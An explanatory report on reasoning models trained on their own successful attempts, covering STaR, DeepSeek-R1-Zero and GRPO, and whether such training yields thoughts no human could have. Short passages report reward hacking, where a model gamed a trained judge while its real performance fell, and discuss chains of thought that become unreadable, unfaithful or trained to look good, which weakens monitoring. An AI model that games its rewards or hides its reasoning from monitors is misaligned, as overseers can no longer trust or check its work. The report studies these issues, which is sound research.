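# Reasoning models trained on their own successful attempts, and whether they can think what humans could not

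## What reasoning models are and what is being asked about them

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it gives an answer, and that learned to do this largely by practice. Developers give it a problem, let it make many attempts, and adjust it to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. OpenAI previewed the first well-known example, o1, in 2024, and in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described the training of its own model, R1, in enough detail for others to copy. The practice problems come with answers but no worked solutions, so nobody shows the model how to reach the answers. People therefore dispute whether such a model only rearranges the human writing it first learned from, or whether practice can lead it to thoughts that people have not had and perhaps could not have.

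### From predicting text to practising on problems

Training starts with text, mostly from the web, which a program cuts into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, explains the training process in the video lecture *Deep Dive into LLMs like ChatGPT* (2025). OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) has a vocabulary of 100,277 tokens, and FineWeb, a public collection of web pages, contains about 15 trillion tokens. The model reads a stretch of text and gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. If the model gave the actual next token a probability of 3 per cent, the training procedure would adjust the model's internal numbers slightly so that the probability would be nearer 4 per cent next time. Repeating this across the whole collection produces a base model, which only continues text in a plausible way. Understanding AI's *Reinforcement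 learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* explains that specialists consider this stage a form of imitation learning, because the model learns to imitate human authors.

In Karpathy's example problem, Emily buys three apples and two oranges. Each orange costs $2, and the total is $13. What does each apple cost?

At each step the model supplies only probabilities for the next token, and a program draws one at random in proportion to them. This is called sampling, and it is why the same problem can lead to a different text each time. One text sets up the equation 3x + 4 = 13. Another works in plain English, reasoning that the oranges come to $4, which leaves $9, and a third of $9 is $3. Another gives the answer without any working. Each complete text, including its answer, is one attempt.

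The chain of thought is the working a model writes before its answer. It helps the model reach the answer as well as showing the reader the steps, because a model can do only a limited amount of computation for each token it writes. If the text runs "(13 − 4) / 3 =", the model has to do the whole calculation in the next token, whereas a longer chain spreads the calculation over more tokens. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper on reading these chains as a safety measure, argues that in the Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, any sufficiently long series of steps that depend on one another has to pass through the written text at some point.

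A program called the verifier then checks the answer. For Emily's fruit, it only has to pick out the final number and compare it with 3, returning a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. In *Lecture 5* of a course on training language models, Nathan Lambert gives a programming example in which code meant to return the nth Fibonacci number is rewarded if it returns 55 for the tenth. In this simple form, the verifier does not check the chain of thought.

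Reinforcement learning uses the reward to change the model. In Karpathy's illustration, a model makes fifteen attempts at a problem and four reach the right answer. Training on those four makes the model slightly more likely to write similar solutions. The updated model then makes new attempts, and the process repeats over tens of thousands of problems. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The idea is older than o1, since a 2022 method called STaR already retrained a model on its own successful attempts. But Lambert notes that it seems to have become practical only with base models from about 2024 onwards.

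### The argument from the training objective

The two stages of training have different objectives. Suppose that pupils on homework sites often forget the second orange, subtract $2 instead of $4, and conclude that an apple costs $3.67. A good predictor of web text assigns that mistake a probability that reflects how often people write it. The verifier gives the mistake no reward. But it gives a clumsy solution the same reward as a textbook one, and would do the same for a page of symbols that no reader could make out, provided the last line was 3. Human writing sets the target for every token in the first stage, while in the second people supply only the problem and its answer.

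In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two writers on the dangers of AI, describe a developer who gives an AI sixteen tries at a mathematics problem and reinforces the chain of thought of whichever try went best. They write that this sort of training "can push AIs to think thoughts no human could think". This claim is a small step in their argument that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Kraus (2025) finds that argument still open in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, but the claim about training can be right or wrong independently of it.

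Karpathy's lecture has a more tentative version. He starts with AlphaGo, the Go program that beat Lee Sedol with the help of a move almost no expert would have played, and observes that under reinforcement learning "nothing prevents you from veering off the distribution" of human play. A language model might likewise find analogies that people would not make, a new strategy for thinking, or a private language that works better for it than English. Karpathy says that the form this would take is unknown, and that it could happen only with a very large and varied set of practice problems.

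His other remarks of 2025 are less enthusiastic. In a review of the year, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes, he describes the strategies that models develop under RLVR as breaking a problem into intermediate calculations and going back and forth over it, both of which are familiar from mathematics homework. According to the summary of Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he also explains why reinforcement learning is "terrible (but everything else is much worse)". The method is crude because one mark covers the entire attempt. If a model makes a mistake in the fruit problem, corrects it and answers 3, the simplest forms of training reinforce the mistake along with the rest.

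Taken alone, the argument shows that nothing confines a model to human ways of thinking, but not that anything pushes it away from them. Human text is full of good methods, so the shortest route to a reward may often be the human one. Karpathy does offer a reason to expect some push. A person writing example solutions for the fruit problem would not know which one suits the model best, because a step that is trivial for a person may be too much for the model to do in one token, while other steps that a teacher would spell out waste tokens. The chain of thought that works best for the model may therefore differ from the one a teacher would write. This seems a good reason to expect odd-looking chains of thought, but a much weaker reason to expect thoughts that no person could have.

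### Prediction has no human ceiling either

The contrast between the two objectives is easy to overdraw. It is tempting to say that a model which only predicts human text can at best become as clever as the people who wrote it, and that reinforcement then removes the cap. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argued that there was never a cap to remove. ("GPT" stands here for any model trained to predict text.)

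His simplest case is a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its two factors. Anyone can write such a list by picking two primes and multiplying them, but a predictor sees the product first and has to factor it, which is extremely hard when the primes are large. Similarly, writing the results section of a scientific paper only requires reporting what the experiment showed, while predicting it perfectly requires knowing the outcome in advance. Foreseeing which mistake somebody will make also takes more understanding than making it.

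Readers disputed how much follows. One commenter under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* accepted that being human is not enough to solve the prediction task, but pointed out that the title is a claim about what the trained models are, which the task alone cannot settle. Another exchange was about the difference between what an objective would reward and what a particular system can achieve. Yudkowsky says that GPT will not succeed in predicting the two factors when the primes are of any significant size. Even granting these objections, the pressure towards better prediction does not stop at human level, and that limited claim is enough for this report.

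Prediction may still put only weak pressure on a model to surpass humans. *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, an essay that favours plain language models over ones trained by open-ended reinforcement, argues this about learning to mimic the writing of human-level minds. The two positions are compatible, because little of the text on the web is as hard to predict as the factors of a large number. Even a predictor with superhuman skill would, when sampled, produce text that looks like people's, including their mistakes. On this view, the verifier changes which output is rewarded. If a model can tell a pupil's likely mistake from the right answer, reinforcement gives it a reason to leave the mistake out, which prediction does not.

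### Two doubts

The attempts come from a model that learned to write from human text. If that model can only produce things a person might have written, then the best of sixteen attempts is also something a person might have written, because selecting an attempt adds nothing new. The method also can't learn from a problem on which every attempt fails, since all the rewards are then 0 and no attempt stands out. Developers choose training problems with this in mind. According to Lambert's survey of training recipes, many keep mainly the problems that the model already solves in roughly 20 to 80 per cent of attempts, and the team behind the open model Olmo 3 discarded any group of attempts that all passed or all failed. The survey also reports, from work on Xiaomi's model MiMo, that the share of mathematics and code in the earlier training limits what reinforcement learning can achieve.

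The usual reply is that the pool changes. Suppose a solution needs two unusual steps, and the base model writes each of them in one attempt out of a thousand. If the steps are independent, both appear together about once in a million attempts, which is too rare to be useful. But if one of the steps also helps by itself on easier problems, practice on those problems can make it common, and the pair then appears in about one in a thousand attempts at the hard problem. If this process repeats for long enough, the model could end up far from where it started without ever taking a step that was improbable at the time. The reply assumes a series of progressively harder problems, which is perhaps what Karpathy's condition about a large and varied stock amounts to. Lambert lists as an open question whether training discovers abilities or only draws out what the base model had already learned.

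The other doubt is that not every task provides a reward. A joke about pelicans (Karpathy's example) can't be marked right or wrong the way a number can. People could mark the jokes, but a thousand rounds of training, with a thousand prompts per round and a thousand attempts per prompt, would give them a billion jokes to read. The standard solution is to have people rank a few thousand jokes, train a second model to reproduce their rankings, and use that model to do the marking. The goal is then to match human taste again, so the argument from the objective is much weaker for such tasks. Tests on code pass or fail, while writing is much harder to judge, and a comment that Willison (2026) reproduced in April gives this as one of two reasons why AI has improved so dramatically at programming. (The other is that businesses pay more for code.) This doubt narrows the argument without refuting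 it, because a model that went beyond people only in mathematics and programming would still have done so in two large fields.

### Four things "new" can mean

People who disagree about whether reasoning models produce anything new are often talking about different things, and it helps to separate four of them.

A piece of text can be new in the sense that it does not appear in the training text. If a word problem has Emily buying 417 apples and 38 oranges at awkward prices, its solution very probably appears nowhere on the web. Base models write unseen sentences all the time, so this kind of novelty is easy to achieve, though it does show that they do more than copy.

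A language model ordinarily gives every token some probability above zero, so it could eventually produce any text. But a solution can still be out of a base model's practical reach if finding it would take too many attempts. If a base model solves a problem in one attempt out of a hundred, the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts is 1 − 0.99^64, or about 47 per cent, and in a thousand attempts success is nearly certain. Training that makes such a model reliable has sharpened an ability it already had. If the rate is one in a trillion, a million attempts give only a one-in-a-million chance, so a model that solves the problem regularly after training has gained something that sampling would not have supplied. Even long multiplication, which schoolchildren do, can be out of reach for a small base model.

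An idea is new to humans if no person has thought of it before, whether or not the base model could already produce it. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) mentions a case from May 2026, when a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics in one shot. The solution was new to mathematicians, but that alone does not show whether reinforcement learning put it within the model's reach or the base model would also have found it given enough attempts.

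Finally, a chain of thought can be impossible for people to follow. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* raises the possibility of models using tokens whose meanings people cannot decode. Such a chain need not contain any new idea. If a model solved the fruit problem with a string of stray symbols ending in "3", the solution would be unreadable, but the arithmetic behind it might still be 13 − 4 = 9. A proof can also be entirely new and still perfectly clear. A jump in test scores, a new theorem and a page of gibberish are therefore evidence about different questions, and applying a finding on one question to another requires further argument.

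Yudkowsky and Soares wrote of "thoughts no human could think", which is a stronger claim than that no human had thought them. When mathematicians read a model's proof and accept it, they show that people can follow the thought once it is in front of them. We can't observe whether somebody would have found the proof with another ten or fifty years of work, and the fact that a problem stayed open for decades is only indirect evidence. To show that no person could have the thought, one would need to identify a human limit that it exceeds, such as how many steps a person could read in a lifetime or how much a person could hold in mind at once. AlphaGo's famous move falls well short of that standard, because Karpathy quotes an estimate that a human player would choose it about one time in 10,000.

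## How STaR retrained a model on its own successful attempts

In 2022 developers had two ways to get a language model to reason in writing. They could train it on thousands of worked solutions written by people, or put a few worked examples in the prompt for it to imitate. A few examples took little work to write, but prompting with them usually gave worse scores than training on a large set of answers without reasoning. *STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner; Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) had the model write the worked solutions itself, and used the known answers to decide which ones to train it on. Today's systems are far larger and use more refined algorithms, but the central step is much the same and is easier to follow in STaR.

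### The loop

STaR starts from a base model, a large set of problems with answers, and about ten worked examples. A round of training goes like this:

1. The model reads the worked examples and then a problem, and writes a chain of thought and an answer.
2. A program compares the answer with the known one. It keeps the whole text if they match and throws it away if they don't.
3. The developers fine-tune the original base model on the surviving texts. Fine-tuning is the same next-token training that produced the base model, continued on a small, chosen collection.
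4. The fine-tuned model attempts the problems again, and a new round begins.

The rounds continue until accuracy stops rising. Each round starts again from the original base model to guard against overfitting, in which a model fits its training texts too closely. Only the written solutions carry over from one round to the next.

Problems that the model gets wrong contribute nothing to the training data, so Zelikman and colleagues added a step they call rationalization, after "rationale", their word for a chain of thought. For each failed problem, they put the right answer into the prompt and ask the model for a chain of thought that leads to it. One question is where you put your grapes just before checking out. With "grocery cart" marked as correct, the model only has to find a reason for it, which is easier than choosing between a cart, a mouth, a supermarket, a fruit basket and a fruit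 market. If the new attempt ends in the right answer, they add it to the training data without the hint, as though the model had produced it without help.

### What it achieved

The model was GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Two of the three tests used existing datasets. CommonsenseQA has multiple-choice questions about everyday life, each with five options, and GSM8K has school math word problems that take two to eight calculation steps. Scores are the percentage of questions answered correctly.

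| How GPT-J was used | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted for the answer alone | 20.9 | 3.0 |
| Prompted with worked examples | 36.6 | 3.1 |
| Fine-tuned on bare answers | 60.0 | 5.8 |
| STaR without rationalization | 68.8 | 10.1 |
| STaR with rationalization | 72.5 | 10.7 |

On CommonsenseQA, STaR nearly matched the 73.0 per cent scored by a GPT-3 model thirty times the size that was fine-tuned on bare answers. People score 89 per cent. On GSM8K, STaR scored almost twice as high as a model trained on bare answers, but still failed nearly nine problems in ten. Rationalization made little difference on GSM8K, where, according to Zelikman and colleagues, it supplied solutions to only 1.2 per cent of the training problems.

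The remaining test was adding two numbers of up to five digits, with the working written out digit by digit. Before training, GPT-J got fewer than 1 per cent of two-digit sums right, even with worked examples in the prompt. After one round with rationalization, it got 32 per cent of them right. After 16 rounds, its accuracy over all lengths was 89.5 per cent, compared with 76.3 per cent for a model trained on 10,000 sums without any working.

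On GSM8K, the model usually took as many calculation steps as the human solution, and where the numbers differed it usually took fewer. In one problem, a van carries 180 bottles of cider, beer and mixtures of the two, and the driver leaves half of each kind at the first house. The human solution works out each kind separately in seven steps, while the model just halved 180. The model's solution is better than the one in the dataset, but any attentive reader could have found it. Zelikman and colleagues also warn that an unusually short solution was more often a mistake that happened to end in the right number.

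### Why keeping the successes is reinforcement learning

Although STaR's training step is ordinary text prediction, it is nearly the same as reinforcement learning with a reward of 0 or 1. The model responds to problem x with chain of thought c and answer a with probability p(c, a | x), and the reward R is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The average reward J is the sum of p(c, a | x) · R over all possible attempts. Wrong attempts add zero to this sum, so J is the probability of a right answer. *Learning to chain-of-thought with Jensen's evidence lower bound* (Tang, Wang and Munos, 2025) uses this fact to connect reinforcement learning with ordinary statistical fitting.

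Reinforcement learning moves the parameters in the direction that raises J fastest. This direction is the gradient, ∇J. Whether an answer is right does not depend on the parameters, so only p changes, and calculus gives ∇p = p · ∇ log p. Therefore

∇J = E[ R · ∇ log p(c, a | x) ]

where E is the average over attempts sampled from the model. To estimate the gradient, a program samples some attempts, computes ∇ log p for each, multiplies by R and takes the average. Raising log p for a given text is exactly what next-token training does, because log p is the sum of the logarithms of the token probabilities. Multiplying by R deletes the failures. What is left is fine-tuning on the successes.

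STaR only approximates this. It takes the most likely token at every step instead of drawing one at random, and it makes several updates on the same batch of texts. Other versions draw many attempts per problem, and what they maximize depends on how they average those attempts. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that sampling until correct attempts turn up, and averaging over those alone, maximizes the logarithm of the success probability p instead of p itself. The slope of log p is 1/p, so a problem that the model solves 1 per cent of the time gets ten times the weight of one that it solves 10 per cent of the time. GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek's R1, maximizes another increasing function of p. Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer any of these to plain accuracy, and a model that always answers correctly would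 score best on all of them.

Discarding failures also keeps training stable, according to *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025), which gives this as the reason why STaR and its relatives are stable. An algorithm can use a failed attempt by lowering its probability, but log p has no lower limit, so this can wreck the model, whereas the probability of a success can only rise to 1. Weng (2025), in *Why We Think*, calls training on filtered solutions "a rudimentary form of reinforcement learning". Under the name rejection sampling, often with a trained model as the judge instead of an answer key, it is among the most widely used and least documented methods of fine-tuning a model to people's preferences, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). When outsiders were still guessing how OpenAI had trained o1, Rush and Ritter, in *Speculations on Test-Time Scaling*,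 listed this approach, which they called "Guess + Check", among four candidates. They liked its simplicity but saw no evidence that it teaches a model to plan or to correct its own mistakes.

### Two methods for one problem

A small example shows how the filter affects which methods a model uses. Suppose a model sometimes sets up an equation (method A) and sometimes guesses from the size of the numbers (method B). It uses A in 20 per cent of attempts and is right in half of them. It uses B in the other 80 per cent and is right in a tenth of them. Out of 100 attempts, 10 succeed through A and 8 through B, so accuracy is 18 per cent. The filter keeps those 18 attempts, and 10 of them, or 56 per cent, use A.

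After an idealised round of training, the model would use the two methods in the same proportions as in the kept attempts, and each method's success rate would be unchanged.

| | Share of attempts using A | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 18% |
| After one round | 56% | 32% |
| After two rounds | 86% | 44% |
| After three rounds | 97% | 49% |

Each round multiplies the ratio of A to B by five, because A succeeds five times as often. Accuracy rises towards 50 per cent but no further, because the model gets no better at A itself. The model improves a great deal through sharpening alone, without acquiring a new method.

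Real training can look much like this. Chen, Li and Zou (2025), in *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, sorted a model's attempts into patterns, such as checking after every step or checking only at the end, and compared them before and after RLVR. On one task, reaching a target number by adding and subtracting numbers from a list, the trained model had shifted heavily towards the most successful pattern. They measured each pattern's success rate by giving the model the opening of an attempt in that pattern and letting it finish, and on this task the rates had barely changed. On their other tasks, which included long sums and harder mathematics, the model also shifted towards better patterns, but they report only that success rates "sometimes" stay nearly unchanged. The idealisation therefore probably leaves out some real improvement within each method.

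The same arithmetic can also favour the wrong method. Suppose the model is so bad at equations that A succeeds in only 5 per cent of attempts, while guessing succeeds in 10 per cent. The filter then makes A rarer every round, even if A would have become far better than guessing with practice. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) proves that something like this can happen in a simple setting. If the base model picks the correct step too rarely, training can reinforce inferior chains of thought that reach the right answer only some of the time.

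### What the model never samples

If we add a method C that always works but that the model never uses, C contributes nothing to the kept attempts, so its share stays at zero after any number of rounds. Going over the same attempts more often does not help either. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) points out that extra passes "cannot make an absent rollout appear" (a rollout is an attempt). Davis and Recht add that no cleverer version of the algorithm avoids this limit. It appeared in practice when STaR was tried on GPT-2, a smaller and older model, which could not start improving even on the sums.

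The share of C is hardly ever exactly zero, so *The Invisible Leash* (2025) treats "never sampled" as a matter of practical access. Suppose C makes up one attempt in a million. With unlimited sampling, its ratio to A would double every round, because C succeeds twice as often, and it would catch up with A in about 18 rounds. But with 10,000 attempts per round, C has only a 1 per cent chance of appearing in the first round, and if it doesn't appear, the training does nothing to raise its share.

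Making more attempts at a problem raises the chance of at least one success, but the gain is small when success is rare. If a model succeeds in 10 per cent of attempts, it has an 81 per cent chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. If it succeeds in 0.1 per cent, that chance is 1.6 per cent, and it needs about 700 attempts for an even chance. STaR made one attempt per problem in each round. Zelikman and colleagues also tried drawing more samples at a higher temperature, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more common, but this produced worse models. The extra attempts produced more correct answers with wrong working, and on arithmetic problems the written working eventually became meaningless.

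A language model uses the same parameters for every problem, whereas the two-method example treats each problem as if it had its own list of methods. An update that makes the model better at carrying a digit in two-digit sums also changes what it writes for three-digit sums. This seems to have happened in STaR. Without rationalization, accuracy on sums of a given length generally stayed poor until the model had become good at sums one digit shorter. In another run, after training on longer sums, the model solved many with nine and ten digits, lengths it had never trained on.

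Later work provides similar evidence. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) took a task on which a model had earned no reward and mixed easier versions into its training. The model then learned the task, though only some easier versions worked. In *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), which trains without answer keys, a model failed all eight initial attempts at each of 3,795 problems and solved about 65 per cent of them at some point later in training. However, eight failures are weak evidence that a problem is out of reach, because a model with a true success rate of 5 per cent would fail eight attempts in a row about two times in three. The two-method example can't show how much practice on other problems will improve a model.

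### Right answers from bad reasoning

The filter checks only the final answer. In one CommonsenseQA question, the model had to choose what a small dog is likely to be barking up at after a squirrel has run to its home. It reasoned, "Squirrels are not small dogs. Therefore, the answer is tree". Because the answer is right, this reasoning would go into the training collection. Other kept solutions merely restated the question. With five options, a blind guess is right 20 per cent of the time, and at least one of 16 blind guesses is right 97 per cent of the time. Extra attempts at a multiple-choice question can therefore fill the collection with solutions that were right only by luck.

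Under some conditions, bad reasoning becomes rarer with each round of retraining. *RL-STaR* (Chang, Lee and colleagues, 2024) analyses a simplified loop whose smallest case has two steps with two options each, where two wrong steps also lead to the right answer. Suppose the model takes each step correctly 60 per cent of the time. It then reaches the right answer through two correct steps in 36 per cent of attempts and through two wrong steps in 16 per cent. The filter keeps both kinds, but 69 per cent of the kept attempts use correct reasoning. If the retrained model takes each step correctly 69 per cent of the time, that share rises to about 84 per cent in the next round and 96 per cent in the one after. A model that starts at 50 per cent on both steps stays there, because two wrong steps are then as common as two correct ones. Chang and colleagues prove more generally that the loop works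 if the model beats random guessing at every step, or at every step but one, provided it does no worse than random guessing at that one.

This result depends on wrong steps usually leading to wrong answers. In addition problems they do, since a wrong carry nearly always makes the total wrong. But the sentence about squirrels doesn't affect the answer. If the model can already produce the answer that dogs bark up trees, it can write anything before that answer and get the same reward. Rationalization makes this even easier. In some runs, training included hints, and the model apparently learned that the hinted answer was always right. When asked where Billy might have waited for his wife to arrive from France, it wrote that people wait for flights at an airport, then gave the hinted answer, "train station".

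Zelikman and colleagues acknowledge that a model might settle on an answer immediately and write the justification afterwards. Checking the answer does not measure what researchers call faithfulness, the extent to which a chain of thought states what actually led the model to its answer. STaR's chains of thought stayed close to human writing largely because of the worked examples at the top of the prompt. When the developers left these examples out of later rounds, the chains of thought drifted increasingly far from the original style.

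## How DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to reason by trial and reward

DeepSeek published R1-Zero alongside R1 in January 2025. It trained R1-Zero without the worked examples that STaR relied on, and used a base model with more than a hundred times as many parameters as STaR's. OpenAI had trained reasoning models earlier but disclosed so little about its methods that outsiders learned far more from DeepSeek.

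### What OpenAI disclosed

In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), dates the company's first convincing results to mid-2023, in a research project called RLSlow. The results persuaded him that the training would work at a larger scale. He and a colleague spent that night at the office, trying to take in that they would see machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves" in their lifetime. He describes the advance as "unlocking the capability of pretrained models to form their own chains of thought". "Unlocking" suggests that the base model already had the capability, but Pachocki gives no algorithm, data or scores, so his account establishes little beyond the date.

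OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. In its announcement, quoted in Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1*, it said that large-scale reinforcement learning had taught the model to use its chain of thought productively, in a "highly data-efficient" process. Willison's *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* reproduces a passage describing how the model learned to correct its mistakes, split difficult steps into easier ones and change its approach when the current one was failing. OpenAI also reported, as quoted in *Test-time compute*, that performance kept improving both with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent thinking. OpenAI did not say what earned a reward, or whether people had written example chains of thought for the model to copy.

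Users could not work this out from the model's output, because OpenAI hid the chain of thought. Pachocki says the main purpose was to protect it from "supervision pressure". A company that shows customers the chain of thought will be tempted to train it to look good, which makes it a poorer guide to what the model is doing. A secondary purpose was to stop competitors from distilling o1 (training their own models on its output).

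### Rewards without examples

DeepSeek described its method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) and later published a revised version in *Nature*, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). The base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token, and had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Developers normally then fine-tune such a model on good answers, many of them written by people, but DeepSeek skipped this step for R1-Zero. In the supplement to the *Nature* version, it explains that human solutions often leave out the reflection and checking that a model needs to learn, so imitating them can make it harder to find better strategies.

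DeepSeek used a prompt that instructed the model to write its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another. The prompt included no instruction to check the work and no suggested problem-solving methods, because DeepSeek wanted to see what would develop without such hints.

Simple verifiers produced the rewards by checking final answers in mathematics and running tests on code. A separate format reward encouraged the model to put its reasoning between the markers. DeepSeek's list of reasoning problems for reinforcement learning includes 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 from programming contests, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because a program could not easily check them.

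DeepSeek decided against using a trained model to judge answers, because during large-scale training the model being trained may learn to produce answers that the judge overrates. Researchers call this reward hacking. DeepSeek saw it happen when it used a trained model to judge helpfulness. The reward kept rising while performance on programming contest problems fell.

DeepSeek also tried two more elaborate methods. The first graded each step of the reasoning, but it was hard to define a step and harder to decide whether an intermediate step was right. The second, inspired by AlphaGo, used tree search to explore many possible continuations and another model to judge unfinished solutions. Text has far more possible continuations than a board game, and DeepSeek could not train that model to judge well enough. DeepSeek says these failures do not prove that the methods can't work. R1-Zero's results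 came from a much simpler signal, a check on the final answer.

### How GRPO turns rewards into training

The training algorithm was group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. For each problem, the model makes a group of attempts. A program gives attempt i a reward rᵢ and converts it into a score Aᵢ, called the advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

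The standard deviation measures how widely the rewards are spread. Suppose the model makes 8 attempts and 2 are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. A right attempt scores (1 − 0.25) / 0.43 = +1.73, and a wrong one scores (0 − 0.25) / 0.43 = −0.58. Training raises the probability of attempts with positive scores and lowers the probability of those with negative scores, in proportion to the score.

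| Right attempts out of 8 | Score of each right attempt | Score of each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

As the first and last rows show, the model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. Training strongly reinforces a single success among seven failures and discourages a single failure among seven successes just as strongly, whereas STaR discarded its failures.

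Because lowering probabilities can wreck a model, the full formula has two safeguards. GRPO maximizes the average over the group of

min( ρᵢAᵢ , clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Aᵢ ) − β · D

Here ρᵢ is the probability that the model now gives to attempt i, divided by the probability it gave when it wrote the attempt. This ratio starts at 1, and the "clip" function keeps it between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε were 0.2, the formula's value would not rise any further once a right attempt had become 20 per cent more likely, or a wrong one 20 per cent less likely. This limits how much each batch of attempts can change the model.

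The other safeguard is D, which measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy of itself. β sets how heavily training penalizes that distance. DeepSeek periodically replaced the reference with the latest version of the model, so the penalty slowed the model's drift without limiting how far it could eventually move from the base model. Keeping the base model as the reference would have held R1-Zero close to human text throughout training. In a smaller run for which DeepSeek lists the settings, it replaced the reference every 400 steps, and each step used 32 problems with 16 attempts at each.

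PPO, an older algorithm, needs a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict an attempt's reward while the attempt is still in progress. DeepSeek points out that this is especially hard for long chains of thought, because the model may later retract what it has written. GRPO avoids the problem by comparing attempts only after they are finished. The drawback is that every token in an attempt gets the same score, which was Karpathy's complaint about this kind of training.

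Yudkowsky and Soares describe a developer who reinforces whichever of sixteen tries went best, whereas GRPO reinforces every attempt that scores above average. In the example with two right answers, both score +1.73, even if one is elegant and the other reaches the right number after a page of confusion. An ingenious method gets extra weight only when the ordinary ones fail, as with the lone success that scores +2.65. On problems that several methods can solve, training favours whatever works reliably.

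### The rise in accuracy

DeepSeek tracked R1-Zero's progress on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school competition with 30 problems a year. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so blind guessing is nearly useless. The base model scored 15.6 per cent. In January 2025 DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero scored 71.0 per cent after training. The revised paper gives 77.9 per cent, as does Nature Asia. On average, the model went from solving about 5 of the 30 problems to about 21 or 23. These scores measure accuracy on a single attempt (pass@1). When DeepSeek took the most common answer from 64 attempts per problem, the January score rose to 86.7 per cent, compared with 83.3 per cent for an early version of o1.

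Accuracy improved most on the hardest problems. On the MATH dataset, which sorts problems into five levels of difficulty, accuracy on the top level rose from about 55 to 90 per cent during training, while accuracy on the easier levels reached 90 to 95 per cent early on and stayed there. R1-Zero did less well in programming contests, with a Codeforces rating of 1,444 against 1,843 for an early version of o1. The reinforcement learning took 512 processors about 198 hours, at a cost DeepSeek puts at $202,000, excluding the training of the base model.

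Some of these test problems may have been in the training text. DeepSeek removed passages that shared a run of ten words or symbols with a test question or its solution, about six million texts in mathematics alone, but it acknowledges that this does not catch paraphrases. AIME 2024 took place before the base model's cutoff of July 2024, so the training text could include online discussions of its problems. The practice problems came only from competitions before 2023. Reinforcement could still have made the model produce a partly memorized solution more often, but this probably doesn't explain most of the rise.

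ARC-AGI-1, a test from outside DeepSeek, gives similar evidence. Its puzzles are designed to be unlike anything a model has seen. *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025), published by ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, reports scores of 14 per cent for R1-Zero and 15.8 per cent for R1. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without this kind of training, scored 5 per cent. Because GPT-4o comes from a different company, comparing it with the DeepSeek models can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. But the small gap between R1-Zero and R1 suggests that R1-Zero lost little or nothing on these puzzles by doing without human examples.

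### Longer chains and second thoughts

During training, R1-Zero's chains of thought grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. It began to go back over earlier steps and try other approaches. To measure this, three people listed ten words that suggest reflection, including "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check". By the end of training, the model used these words five to seven times as often as at the start. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more frequent after step 8,000.

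The training did not reward length or rechecking directly, but rewarding right answers can encourage both. Rechecking raises the success rate when the model often makes mistakes that it can notice. Suppose that on a hard problem the model succeeds in 10 per cent of attempts without rechecking and 30 per cent of attempts with it. If the model starts out rechecking in 2 per cent of attempts, and each round of training triples the ratio of attempts with rechecking to attempts without, as in the idealised filter used for STaR, it will recheck in about 62 per cent of attempts after four rounds. On an easy problem, where the success rates might be 95 and 97 per cent, the share would hardly change.

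DeepSeek's best-known example is what it calls the "aha moment". An intermediate version of R1-Zero had to find the sum of the real solutions of

√(a − √(a + x)) = x, where a is greater than 1.

The model squared both sides, rearranged and squared again, which gave x⁴ − 2ax² − x + (a² − a) = 0. Then it wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It returned to the original equation to work through it step by step.

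Going back is sensible here because squaring can introduce false solutions. The new equation has four real roots, but only one solves the original. A student who added all four would answer 0, because the equation has no x³ term. The right answer is (√(4a − 3) − 1) / 2. If a is 3, this gives 1, which is correct because √(3 − √4) = 1.

The excerpt DeepSeek printed is less impressive than its fame suggests. After the exclamation, the model squares both sides as before and proposes squaring them again, and the excerpt ends without an answer. It shows the model starting over, but not having an insight. DeepSeek presented it as showing that a model with the right incentives develops advanced strategies without being taught them. The growth in response length and in reflective words is better evidence for this, because it covers the whole of training.

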